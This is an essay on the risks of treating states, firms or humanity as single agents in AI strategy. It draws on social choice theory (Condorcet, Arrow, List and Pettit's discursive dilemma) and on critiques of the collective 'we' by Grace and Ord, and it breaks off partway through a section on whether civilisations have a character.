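# Treating states, firms or "humanity" as agents with a single will: the risks for AI strategy

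## What does it mean to treat a state, a firm or humanity as one agent?

Collective-agent framing means describing a group as one actor with its own beliefs, aims and choices. People routinely talk this way. Newspapers report what Beijing wants, investors ask what Apple thinks of the market, and historians write that Britain decided to fight. The political scientist Alexander Wendt writes in *The state as person in international theory* (2004) that the idea of a corporate body having a personality dates from the Middle Ages, but that people in the West did not routinely apply it to states until the eighteenth century. Nearly every school of international relations now relies on it. In Wendt's experience, though, most scholars say it is only a useful fiction when pressed on whether a state really is a person.

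Writers on AI strategy, who ask how governments and companies should act as AI systems grow more powerful, have adopted the habit of treating a state, a firm or humanity as one agent. Whether this misleads them depends a good deal on what they use it for.

### Three sentences and four assumptions

Treating a country as one agent means describing it as if it had a single budget and a single set of wants, like a household. The question in the title of Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes the US this way. Pacing means deliberately running research on the most capable AI below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. If the US did this, companies might lose revenue, the public might be safer from accidents, and defence officials would worry about rivals. These gains and losses form a single account only if some office adds them up. The country's computing power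 also has many owners. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, but that is a national total. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack recognises this difficulty in the essay's first objection, which is that China might pool its computing power when the US can't.

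In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes of Anthropic, the AI company he runs, "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit." For this to be true of the company as well as its chief executive, the people who schedule research, sign computing contracts and approve releases must generally put caution above speed, or follow someone who does.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." But humanity has no treasury or office to receive that power, which will go to particular companies, ministries and users. Amodei partly concedes this in the rest of the sentence, where he questions whether "our social, political, and technological systems" are mature enough to wield it.

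Read literally, sentences like these need four things to hold:

1. One set of aims. The members want the same things, or a settled ranking overrides their private ones.
2. Shared information. What one part of the group knows, the rest can act on.
3. One point of decision. Some person or body makes choices that count as the group's.
4. Reliable execution. Once that person or body has chosen, everyone else carries the choice out.

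Wendt gives a similar list for the "rational actor" of international relations theory: an identity that lasts over time, beliefs about the environment, transitive desires (someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water) and the ability to choose rationally, usually by maximising expected utility. The list leaves out the ability to carry out a decision. A person who decides to raise an arm can normally do so, but for a ministry with fifty thousand employees, carrying out a decision can be most of the problem.

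The four assumptions can each hold to a greater or lesser degree. A firm of six people in one room may come close to meeting them all. Humanity has some common aims, presumably including survival, but no person or body that decides for it as a whole.

### Some terms

A *unitary actor* is a state or organisation that an analyst models as a single decision-maker with consistent preferences. A football supporter who says that a rival club "wants to sell its striker" is using such a model, even if the club's owner and manager disagree about the sale. Realism, the school of thought that explains world politics mainly by the interests and power of states, also uses this model. According to an introductory text from E-International Relations, national interests lead the state to "speak and act with one voice".

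*Group agent* is a more demanding term, because it describes the group itself and not only somebody's model of it. A group agent is a group whose members have organised it so that it forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them fairly consistently. A housing co-operative with a constitution, an elected committee and a treasurer may qualify, but the people waiting for a bus outside it do not. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that such agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them. They think that whether companies, churches and states are group agents affects how to explain what these bodies do and whether to hold them responsible for it.

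A *faction* is part of a group whose members share an aim that the other members do not, and work together to get the group to adopt it. The parents on a school board who want to close the old building are a faction.

A *principal* relies on an *agent* to act for them, as when a homeowner hires an estate agent to sell a house. The owner wants the best price, while the agent may prefer a quick sale and knows the local market better. "Agent" here means a representative. In the broader sense, an agent is anything that acts on beliefs and aims, which includes a burglar as well as an estate agent.

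### When does a group count as an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), proposed judging whether a thing has beliefs by how well we can predict its behaviour when we treat it as a rational agent. He called this the intentional stance. We work out what the thing ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those aims. He distinguished this from predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or from its design, as anyone does who reads the setting on an alarm clock and expects it to ring. If the intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in quantity, then for Dennett the thing really does have beliefs. People are free to take the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. The test excludes some things, such as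 Dennett's imagined lectern, which stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. That prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and picked its beliefs and desires to fit.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit applies the test to agents made up of other agents. An observer can often predict a company well by treating it as having goals, a strategy and beliefs about its market. For a random crowd, it works better to think about the individuals and the physics of how crowds move. Kulveit offers this as a working rule, and acknowledges having no satisfactory answer yet to the deeper question of what makes some collections of agents, but not others, into a larger agent.

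A reader's comment below the dialogue uses a toy model to show that a group can fail to act like a single agent even when each member's choice makes sense. Two people each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and the outcome is the pair of results. In the model, a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function would make it the single best choice. If both people toss, each of them alone shows intent, since each might be playing a guessing game against an opponent who would predict any fixed choice. The pair doesn't show intent, because its joint choice makes the four outcomes equally likely, and no utility function ranks that above getting the best of the four for certain. If both had simply named a side, the pair would have shown intent too.

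Successful predictions from the intentional stance tend to be coarse. Dennett observed that in chess it cuts a long list of legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen. We may well be able to use it to predict that a politician will side with the unions, but not the politician's exact words. One of his examples involves a group. If a US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could predict, without knowing the cabinet's factions, that the president would confer with the cabinet and that the cabinet would support suspending him.

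The stance also can't always settle what an agent believes or wants. Dennett thought that when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. It seems fair to extend this to a government whose ministries work against one another, so the question of what it "really" wants may have no answer.

### Four uses of the same words

Writers describe a group as one agent for brevity, or to predict, advise or assign responsibility. These uses rest on different assumptions, so a phrase that is harmless in one use can mislead in another.

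"Washington imposed a tariff" is shorthand for a list of names. It works if there is a recognised point of decision, so that speaker and listener would name the same people if asked. Without one, the phrase has no definite meaning. In September 2026 the speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the country its edge over China, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress, so it was unclear what "the US" wanted. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who said that both camps wanted to contain China. There is some support for this reading, since Johnson and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, both spoke of staying ahead of China, and Qi finds the same aim in Amodei's September essay. But it is an interpretation, and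 a writer who shortens it to "the US wants to contain China" presents it as fact.

The prediction "China will race" assumes that China has one set of aims, or at least behaves as steadily as if it did. A group with internal disputes can remain predictable as long as the same faction keeps winning. When another faction takes control, the forecast fails, and a forecaster who didn't know about the factions gets no warning. Gaps in information can also make the forecast fail, since a leader will not react to a danger that subordinates have kept quiet about.

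Some bad predictions, however, have nothing to do with hidden factions. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers the claim that the US would pass laws against AI risk but cannot, because China "would barge ahead". If so, Grace replies, China would be in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and the US would go along. Grace's reply treats both countries as single actors, as the claim does, and shows that the claim fails to think through what two such actors would do. Finding this error doesn't require looking inside either country. Another error, illustrated by Dennett's lectern, is to explain whatever Beijing does by a "national interest" worked out afterwards, which predicts nothing.

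Advice such as "we should pause" is useful only if "we" refers to someone who can make that decision and reliably carry it out. The title of a Brookings discussion among policy experts, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), uses a "we" that excludes China but could mean Congress, the president, the AI companies or American voters, each of whom would have to do something different. Grace has long complained about this loose "we", and Amodei's September essay contains a good example. When Amodei writes there that "we" tried to put caution before speed, the word refers to Anthropic, but a few lines later, in "we must slow the pace", it also includes Anthropic's competitors. Such advice can fail even when every reader agrees with it, because each can wait for somebody else to act. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, sorts its proposals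 by who could carry them out, with one part on principles for legislation, which can bind every developer in a jurisdiction, and another on steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, which bind only Anthropic.

Treating a group as one agent can also mean holding it responsible, as in "the company is to blame". Wendt distinguishes psychological persons, who have certain mental capacities, from legal persons, who have rights and obligations, and moral persons, who are accountable for their actions under a moral code. Predictions are about psychological persons. Legal personhood rests wholly on social recognition. Courts in medieval Europe tried animals, with juries and punishments, though no animal could have understood the proceedings. A court can therefore fine a company without first showing that it has anything like a mind, and a state still owes money borrowed by a government that left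 office long ago.

Moral blame usually requires more, namely that the wrongdoer knew or should have known, so it depends on what information people shared. Suppose one engineer knows that a safety test failed, another knows that the release is tomorrow, and nobody at the company knows both facts. "The company knew" is then true of no one who works there. The company may still deserve blame, because somebody should have made sure the two engineers talked, but the fault is bad organisation rather than recklessness, and the remedy is different. Conversely, if three managers did know both facts, blaming "the company" shields them and puts part of the penalty on shareholders and staff who had no say.

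### A weak complaint and a strong one

Critics of treating a group as one agent make two complaints, which are easily confused. The weaker one is that the shorthand hides useful detail. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, compare research that treats a government agency as a unified whole with research on the individuals inside it. They favour studying individuals because the mechanisms are then clear, specific and testable. But they grant that the whole-agency approach, though it hides internal conflict, yields "powerful understandings of the cumulative performance of the agency". Someone who accepts only this complaint can still treat the group as a single actor when making the main forecast. Evidence for the complaint would be a series of cases in which the single-actor account got the outcome right and studying the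 group's internal workings explained the remaining details, such as why a rule came out when it did or why it contains an odd exemption.

The strong form of the objection to treating a group as one agent is that it produces wrong forecasts and advice addressed to nobody. Examples of divided governments are not enough to support this, because a badly divided government can still do what a single actor in its position would have done. A better test would give two analysts the same public information, have one model the group as a single actor and the other model its factions, and record their differing predictions in advance. The objection gains support if the factional model often predicts better. Recording the predictions matters because an analyst looking back can nearly always find some faction to explain what happened, which makes the factional model as easy to fit to past events as the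 unitary one. Retrospective studies, including Graham Allison's comparison of rival models of the Cuban missile crisis, can therefore hardly settle the matter alone. For advice, the evidence would be proposals that stalled because no office had the power to carry them out, compared with similar proposals that named an office and went through.

Defenders of treating groups as agents can point to its success. Wendt argues that it gives reliable predictions from relatively little information about individuals, and that no more precise concept of the state has replaced the personified one. On this view, it would be a miracle if an idea that worked so well referred to nothing real. The idea's long life adds little to the evidence from its predictions, since people can cling to a forecasting method that has never worked, such as astrology, which is Dennett's example. Even a good record of predictions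 would answer the strong complaint only if analysts who modelled the factions had tried the same cases and done no better.

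## Can a group have a consistent will?

One of the four assumptions behind a sentence like "the US wants to slow down" is that the group has consistent aims. A group can lack them even when every member has orderly preferences. Majority voting can combine three sensible rankings into a group preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can also combine three consistent sets of opinions into a contradictory one. Whether a group counts as an agent depends largely on how it handles these two problems.

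### Three blocs and three AI policies

Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size and must choose between pausing work on the most capable AI, licensing the companies that do it, and racing ahead without restrictions. The safety bloc prefers a pause, then licences, then a race. The industry bloc prefers licences, then a race, then a pause, because it represents large companies that could easily get licences and would lose most from a pause. The start-up bloc wants a race, but prefers a pause to licences because a pause would stop everybody, while only big companies could afford a licence.

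| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Pause | License | Race |
| Industry | License | Race | Pause |
| Start-up | Race | Pause | License |

If the legislature votes on the policies in pairs, the pause beats licences with the votes of the safety and start-up blocs. Licences beat the race with the votes of the safety and industry blocs. But the race beats the pause with the votes of the industry and start-up blocs. Whatever the legislature picks, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative, so it has no favourite policy, although each bloc has one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

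A chair who sets the agenda can exploit a cycle. Suppose the legislature votes on two policies and then pits the winner against the third. If the chair saves the pause for last, licences beat the race and then lose to the pause. Licences or the race would also win if saved for last.

This trick can fail if the blocs look ahead. When the pause comes last, the industry bloc can see that a first-round win for licences, its favourite, will lead to the pause, which it likes least. So it votes for the race, which goes on to beat the pause. A chair who wants a pause can still get one from far-sighted blocs by putting licences last, because the safety and start-up blocs will then back the pause in the first round to keep licences from winning. Either way, the result mostly reflects the chair's wishes rather than "what the legislature wanted".

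### What Arrow proved

Condorcet's example might show only that majority voting is a bad method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved something much more general. Arrow looked for a procedure that would take each member's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. It had to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

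- Unrestricted domain. The procedure works for every possible combination of rankings. With three people, three options and ties allowed, there are 2,197 of these.
- Social ordering. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship. There is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
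- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Under Arrow's theorem, no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as in the example of the three blocs. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the legislature, all three policies tie on three points. Suppose the start-up bloc moves licences above the pause and changes nothing else. Licences rise to four points and the race stays at three, so the group now prefers licences to the race, although no bloc has changed how it ranks those two.

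In 1954 James Buchanan objected that Arrow was demanding from groups a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Anyone who treats a country as one person faces the same objection, and needs to explain why a group such as a legislature should have a ranking of its options at all. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Without one, the chair's choice of agenda can affect the outcome, so consistency matters in practice even if we don't think of legislatures as people.

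Requiring less than a full ranking does not help much either. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be, the only procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can veto a group preference. A government that acts only when a few powerful ministries all agree looks rather like this.

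The theorem concerns procedures that must handle any preferences people might have, so it can't show that a particular group has no consistent ranking today. A cabinet whose members agree, for example, has one. The problem disappears when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only method that handles every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds positively to changes in votes. Cycles may also be uncommon. If three blocs each ranked three options at random, without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, though the share grows with the number of options.

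Unlike random preferences, real ones often follow a common scale, such as strictness, which here runs from the pause through licences to the race. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favourite point on such a scale and likes options less the further they lie from it. The median voter's favourite then ranks first. In the legislature, only the start-up bloc breaks this pattern, because it ranks licences, the middle option, last. If it preferred licences to a pause, licences would beat both other options and the cycle would disappear. A forecaster who knows only each bloc's favourite policy therefore can't tell whether the legislature has a coherent preference, because that depends on the start-up bloc's second choice, which the bloc may never have announced.

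Scholars have drawn very different conclusions from Arrow's theorem. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone carry too little information, and that when judging welfare it may be right to also compare how much people gain or lose. According to List's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists have moved past the pessimistic reading and study the trade-offs between imperfect procedures. This approach seems more useful here, since the same trade-offs arise when a group combines its members' opinions about facts.

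### The board that contradicts itself

The three members of an AI company's board agree that they must release a model if and only if its tests are adequate and its safeguards hold. Ana thinks both conditions are met, Ben doubts only the safeguards, and Cleo doubts only the tests.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards hold? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
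| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board has accepted both conditions for release but rejected release. Each member reasoned correctly, yet the board's judgments contradict each other. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where a majority of judges may find that a contract was valid, a majority that the defendant broke it, and a majority that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that decides every question by majority vote risks contradicting itself, and avoiding this sometimes means overruling a majority.

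They also proved that replacing majority voting with another formula doesn't remove the dilemma. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, the person accepts it or its denial), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from the accepted claims). No procedure can guarantee group judgments with these same three properties if it also meets three conditions:

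- Universal domain. It accepts any combination of such individual judgments.
- Anonymity. It makes no difference who holds which opinions.
- Systematicity. It treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict.

Most of the proof can be given using the board example. Two members accept that the tests are adequate, two accept that the safeguards hold, and two deny that both conditions are met. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equally many supporters must get the same verdict, so the board has to accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the denial that both conditions are met, so completeness requires it to accept that they are. This implies that the tests are adequate, which the board did not accept. Larger boards with an odd number of members face the same problem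 if the extra members come in pairs, one accepting both conditions and the other neither. If a board with an even number of members splits equally over whether both conditions are met, it must accept both that they are and that they are not, or accept neither.

The condition most open to question is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves describe as demanding. It is unclear why a board should treat a technical finding about tests exactly as it treats a decision to release. But the difficulty also arises under other conditions. Later theorists used ones closer to Arrow's, including a ban on dictators, and *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) describes how they worked out which sets of connected questions lead to the difficulty. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) presents three versions of the field's "canonical theorem" and applies it to Arrow's own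 result.

### Ways out, and what they cost

If the board voted only on the conditions and derived its decision from the results, it would release the model against the wishes of two of its three members. List and Pettit give a starker example, in which the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If there are three workers and each doubts a different condition, all three oppose the purchase. Yet each condition has majority support, so voting on the conditions commits them to buying the guard.

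Voting on conditions also tempts people to misreport their views. Ben thinks the tests are fine, but if he votes honestly, the model will be released with safeguards he distrusts. He can stop the release by also voting against the tests. Someone also has to decide which questions count as conditions. One director may think the tests and safeguards should settle whether to release, while another is more sure that release would be reckless and infers that the tests or the safeguards must be flawed.

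Another way to make a group consistent is to let one person decide. If the chief executive's judgments count as the company's, the company will be as consistent as the chief executive is. But other people's opinions will no longer matter, and "the company believes" will mean only that the chief executive believes it. List and Pettit think it is more realistic to have someone step in only when the group is about to contradict itself, and to let members appeal. They find something like this in companies, where directors have implicit authority to keep the company consistent and shareholders can revolt.

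The board might also decide the questions in a fixed order and treat earlier decisions as binding. The earlier decisions then logically determine the answer to the last question, whatever the members think of it.

| Order of questions | What the board ends up holding | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, safeguards, release | Both conditions hold, so release | Ben and Cleo, on release |
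| Release, tests, safeguards | No release, tests adequate, so the safeguards fail | Ana and Cleo, on safeguards |
| Release, safeguards, tests | No release, safeguards hold, so the tests are inadequate | Ana and Ben, on tests |

All three records are consistent, and the members' opinions are the same in each. A chair who wants the model released will put release last. One who wants to spare the testing team will put the safeguards last, and the company may then spend months repairing safeguards that most of its board considers sound. Events can also set the order without anyone planning it. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. When it has to decide in September whether to cut other programmes, it must accept the cuts or break one of its promises.

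Finally, the board could accept a claim only if a large majority supports it. For three connected questions, any threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions. Fewer than a third of the members can then reject each accepted claim, so at least one member must accept them all, and that member's views are consistent. But a board of three would need unanimity, and Ana, Ben and Cleo don't all agree about the tests, the safeguards or the release, so the board would have no view on any of them. List and Pettit observe that most groups working this way would end up in "suspended animation". In practice, the status quo usually continues when a group has no view, which favours whoever prefers it.

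### Is Congress a "they"?

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used these results to argue against asking what Congress intended by a law. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes his best-known line: "Congress is a 'they,' not an 'it.'" Individual legislators have intentions, but they vote for the same bill for different reasons, and there is no clear way to combine those reasons. If their preferences also form a cycle, some other bill could have beaten the one that passed, so the result depends partly on the order of votes and on who controls that order. Aldrich and Shepsle (1997) write in *Explaining Institutional Change* that an institution's procedures often have "significant if not decisive effects" on the outcome.

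Suppose the three-bloc legislature passes a licensing law even though two of the blocs prefer a pause. It is true that the legislature chose licences, but false that it preferred them to a pause. Shepsle's argument is strong against claims about what the legislature prefers, and a forecaster needs such claims to predict how it will respond when someone proposes a pause next year.

Shepsle is far from alone in doubting legislative intent. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools of legal thought agree that Congress has no actual intention on the difficult questions that tend to reach the courts. The legal scholar Richard Ekins, whose book is the subject of the New Rambler review, disagrees. He argues that adding up legislators' intentions is the wrong way to find the legislature's, and defends the legislature as a group capable of intention. Doerfler (2017),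 in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that Congress has no collective intention, but rejects Shepsle's reason and argues instead that Congress lacks the structure of delegation that a corporation has. If Doerfler is right, Congress's lack of intentions doesn't show that a company or a ministry lacks them too.

### Groups that correct themselves

Those who believe in group agents usually start with organisations that have a formal decision structure. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation's internal decision structure, meaning its lines of authority and its rules about what counts as a company decision, turns the acts of individuals into acts of the company. Suppose three executives vote to delay a model that failed a test required by company policy. One fears an accident, another wants to annoy the sales department, and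 the third is copying the boss. On French's view, the company still delayed the model because of the failed test. The weakness of this argument is that an organisation chart may differ greatly from how people really decide things. If the executives would have delayed the model anyway and looked for a test result afterwards, French's method would still treat the failed test as the company's reason, even though it motivated none of them.

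List and Pettit's *Group agency* answers that worry better because it examines what groups do when their judgments clash. A group that means to act on its judgments can't keep contradictory ones for long, so it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. If the worker-owned company votes on the conditions, it adopts a view that none of its members holds. We therefore can't find out what such a group thinks about a question by counting its members' opinions on it. We have to know their opinions on related questions, what the group has already decided and how it settles conflicts.

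Wendt extends the argument to states. The opposing view, which Wendt associates with the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that a group's intention is nothing more than its members' intentions plus their knowledge that they share them. Wendt collects several objections to this. People can carry out a policy they don't personally favour, to avoid conflict or because they accept the vote. A state's aims can survive a complete change of members. States impose sanctions and fight wars, which no individual can do, and no individual in a modern state knows everything involved in fighting a war. Finally, an account that describes the members as citizens already assumes the state it is meant to explain away.

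The strongest of these objections is that people carry out policies they voted against, because the group's decision explains behaviour that their own preferences would not. No individual can wage war, but that shows only that groups do things together, which nobody denies. Outlasting its members doesn't show that a group has a will either, since a queue can continue after everyone in it has been replaced.

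Wendt's claim is also fairly modest. It applies to groups with a central authority that can bind their members, not to looser ones such as a poetry-reading group, where people share a goal but nobody is in charge. Most states qualify, while the European Union is a mixed case. Wendt claims only that states have intentions, and thinks that on an ordinary materialist view they can't be conscious.

The board does pose a problem for one of Wendt's formulations, that two states whose members had identical intentions would themselves have identical intentions. Ana, Ben and Cleo held the same opinions in all three rows of the table, but their board reached three different sets of conclusions. To keep the formulation, we would have to count the members' acceptance of a particular procedure among their intentions. That is reasonable, but then anyone trying to work out what a state wants must study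 its procedures as well as its people.

*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, also questions whether any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. The first point is surely right, but it doesn't refute the realists, because no person is a perfect agent either. A group's agency depends on whether it corrects itself often enough for its own commitments to help explain what it does.

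We can test whether a group is an agent or only a tally of its members' views by looking at cases where its earlier commitments conflicted with what most members, or the strongest faction, wanted at the time. Current opinion should win every time if the group is only a tally, whereas an agent should sometimes keep the commitment, or openly revise it and bring its other policies into line. Suppose a company has promised independent testing before every release, and most of its executives now want to skip it. Waiting for the test would be some evidence of agency, as would changing the promise once, for stated reasons, and then keeping the new one. Rewriting the promise whenever it becomes inconvenient would be evidence against agency.

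Two other things could produce the same pattern. One is inertia: an old policy may survive because nobody got round to removing it. Inertia tends to leave contradictory policies in place, whereas correction removes one of them. The other is a powerful boss whose personal consistency is mistaken for the company's. The best evidence on that is whether the consistency lasts after the boss leaves. Observing that the group always does what one person wants isn't enough, because that person may simply follow the majority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing Arrow's "dictator".

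### A checklist for group agency

The arguments so far suggest six questions to ask about any group that someone describes as wanting or deciding something.

1. Is there a procedure whose results the members recognise as the group's decisions?
2. Does the group treat its past decisions as limits on new ones, and is it somebody's job to notice conflicts?
3. When a conflict comes up, does the group resolve it, even against a current majority or a powerful faction?
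4. Would the group have reached the same decision if someone else had set the agenda?
5. Do its aims outlast changes of leader and members?
6. Do members who opposed a decision help to carry it out?

A group is an agent only if the answers to the first three questions and the sixth are yes. The answers to the fourth and fifth show whose aims we are looking at. If the answer to the fourth is no, the agenda-setter's aims may predict the group's next decision better than the group's own record does. If the answer to the fifth is no, it makes sense to study the leader.

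Ana, Ben and Cleo's board fails while it votes on each issue separately, because it leaves the contradiction unresolved. The same board can pass once it adopts a rule for settling such conflicts and the staff obey the result. Humanity fails the first question. Congress passes it easily, since everyone knows how a bill becomes law, but does much worse on the fourth. A company that does whatever its founder says may look like the most unified actor and still fail the third and fifth.

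A group may have a consistent will on one subject and not on another. A government may keep a steady policy on its borders for decades, with officials who find and remove inconsistencies, yet have no settled view on AI because its ministries have never had to reconcile theirs. So it is safer to ask whether a group is an agent on a particular matter than whether it is one in general. Even a group without a consistent will may be predictable enough to model as a single actor.

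## Who is "we" when people say what humanity should do about AI?

Humanity has no procedure for making decisions, yet many writers on AI tell it what to do. They mostly say "we", which can mean the whole species in one sentence and the staff of one company in the next. A reader who pictures the wrong group is likely to overlook options or count on impossible ones.

### The options that "we" leaves out

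Grace thinks that when people say what "we" should do about slowing AI, they generally mean one of four groups: the United States, the AI safety community (people who work on the dangers of advanced AI), themselves, or themselves and their readers. They seldom say which. When they find no good move for that group, they conclude that no good move exists, without considering what anyone else could do.

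Grace's clearest case concerns the AI safety community. Some people opposed any attempt to slow AI because the researchers building it, who are often friends of that community, would feel betrayed. Grace doubts that it would be a betrayal, since those researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either. Even if it were, only the safety community would be betraying them. A trade union or an insurance company that asked for slower progress would not. The objection is at most a reason for one group to stay out of the campaign, but people took it as a reason to give up on the campaign altogether.

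The argument that the US can't regulate AI because China would push ahead also takes "we" to mean Americans. If Grace is right that this situation would leave China well placed to propose a mutual slowdown, anyone who wants one has good reason to talk to people in China. An American who asks only what "we" should do is likely to overlook this option.

Grace's observation that China's leaders are well placed to propose restraint makes no difference if they would rather race than slow down together. She answers that if advanced AI is very likely to destroy every country, Chinese leaders have the same reason to avoid it as American ones, and may only need to hear the case. This argument works if the danger is great and the leaders come to believe in it. At lower odds of disaster, the incentives can favor either racing or restraint, as her payoff tables show.

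Grace also finds it odd that people assume they can influence only their own country. She grants that the US is probably more likely than Estonia to take your advice if you live in the US, but "not infinitely" more likely. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back. A friendly reply from a researcher suggests that the conversation is possible, though it is far from a change in government policy.

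Many people can also act the same way without forming a group agent. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain by it, or wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look strange. As far as Grace knows, countries have held back from cloning humans without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. So the restraint people call for when they say "humanity should not build this" might happen without any decision by humanity. How far these cases apply to AI depends on what developers expect to gain. Eating sand offers no profit, whereas a company that thinks it can build a powerful AI system safely expects an enormous profit.

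When restraint does require someone to act, the group acting can be quite small. Grace lists steps that scientists, funders, hardware makers or journals could take, and mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked with colleagues in the 1940s to keep published nuclear research from helping Germany. In that case, "we" meant a few physicists and editors.

### Humanity as a teenager

The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses the widest possible "we" in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*. He describes how people's ethical questions widened from what each of them should do to what their societies should do and, in recent centuries, what the whole world should do. Ord wants to go further and take the perspective of humanity itself, including the hundred billion people who have already lived and all those yet to be born. He thinks nuclear weapons made this necessary because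 they gave one generation the power to end human history.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls humanity "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", and proposes that it has virtues and vices of its own. *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes the passage and gives prudence, patience and self-discipline as examples of such virtues. Ord leaves open whether they matter morally in themselves or are only a useful way to diagnose weaknesses. He also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours has existed for about 200,000, which would make us sixteen in a human life of eighty years. Like many sixteen-year-olds, he writes, humanity is quickly getting stronger and is careless about long-term consequences.

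He admits that humanity "is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he replies that this is true of every collective agent, and we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. The point of talking about humanity this way is to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together, and what responsibilities they share.

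Comparing humanity to a company or country seems to overstate its ability to act as a single agent. A company whose directors disagree still has a board that can vote and staff who carry out its decisions. Humanity has no such board. If humanity also includes everyone who has ever lived or will live, most of its members could never take part in a decision, and the living would have to act for them, as trustees act for a child.

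The rest of Ord's defence is stronger. We can ask what people could achieve together without assuming they already form an agent, just as an engineer can ask how much traffic a bridge would carry before it is built. We can also say that extinction would be bad for humanity, because something can have interests without making choices, as a forest benefits from rain.

Speaking of humanity as a single agent becomes a problem when writers give it advice. Ord writes that "we can pull back from the brink if we choose." But humanity has no means of choosing the way a sixteen-year-old can choose to drive more slowly, and that is most of the problem. Amodei uses a similar image in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he recalls a character in the film *Contact* who wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He expects AI to "test who we are as a species". If we failed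 that test, most of the people included in "we" would never have had a say in how AI was built.

### Does civilisation have a character?

Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, tries to interpret Ord's idea more literally. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-lasting and highly coordinated social structure that changes its surroundings in an organised way. He thinks it would need a character, some ability to choose and some control over its actions to have virtues or vices.

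Sandberg uses historical evidence to argue that civilisations have character. Viking settlers wintered opportunistically and then stayed, Greek cities planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. These differences reflect attitudes to risk and the future. He concludes that today's global civilisation plausibly has a character too, and that it could have had a different one.

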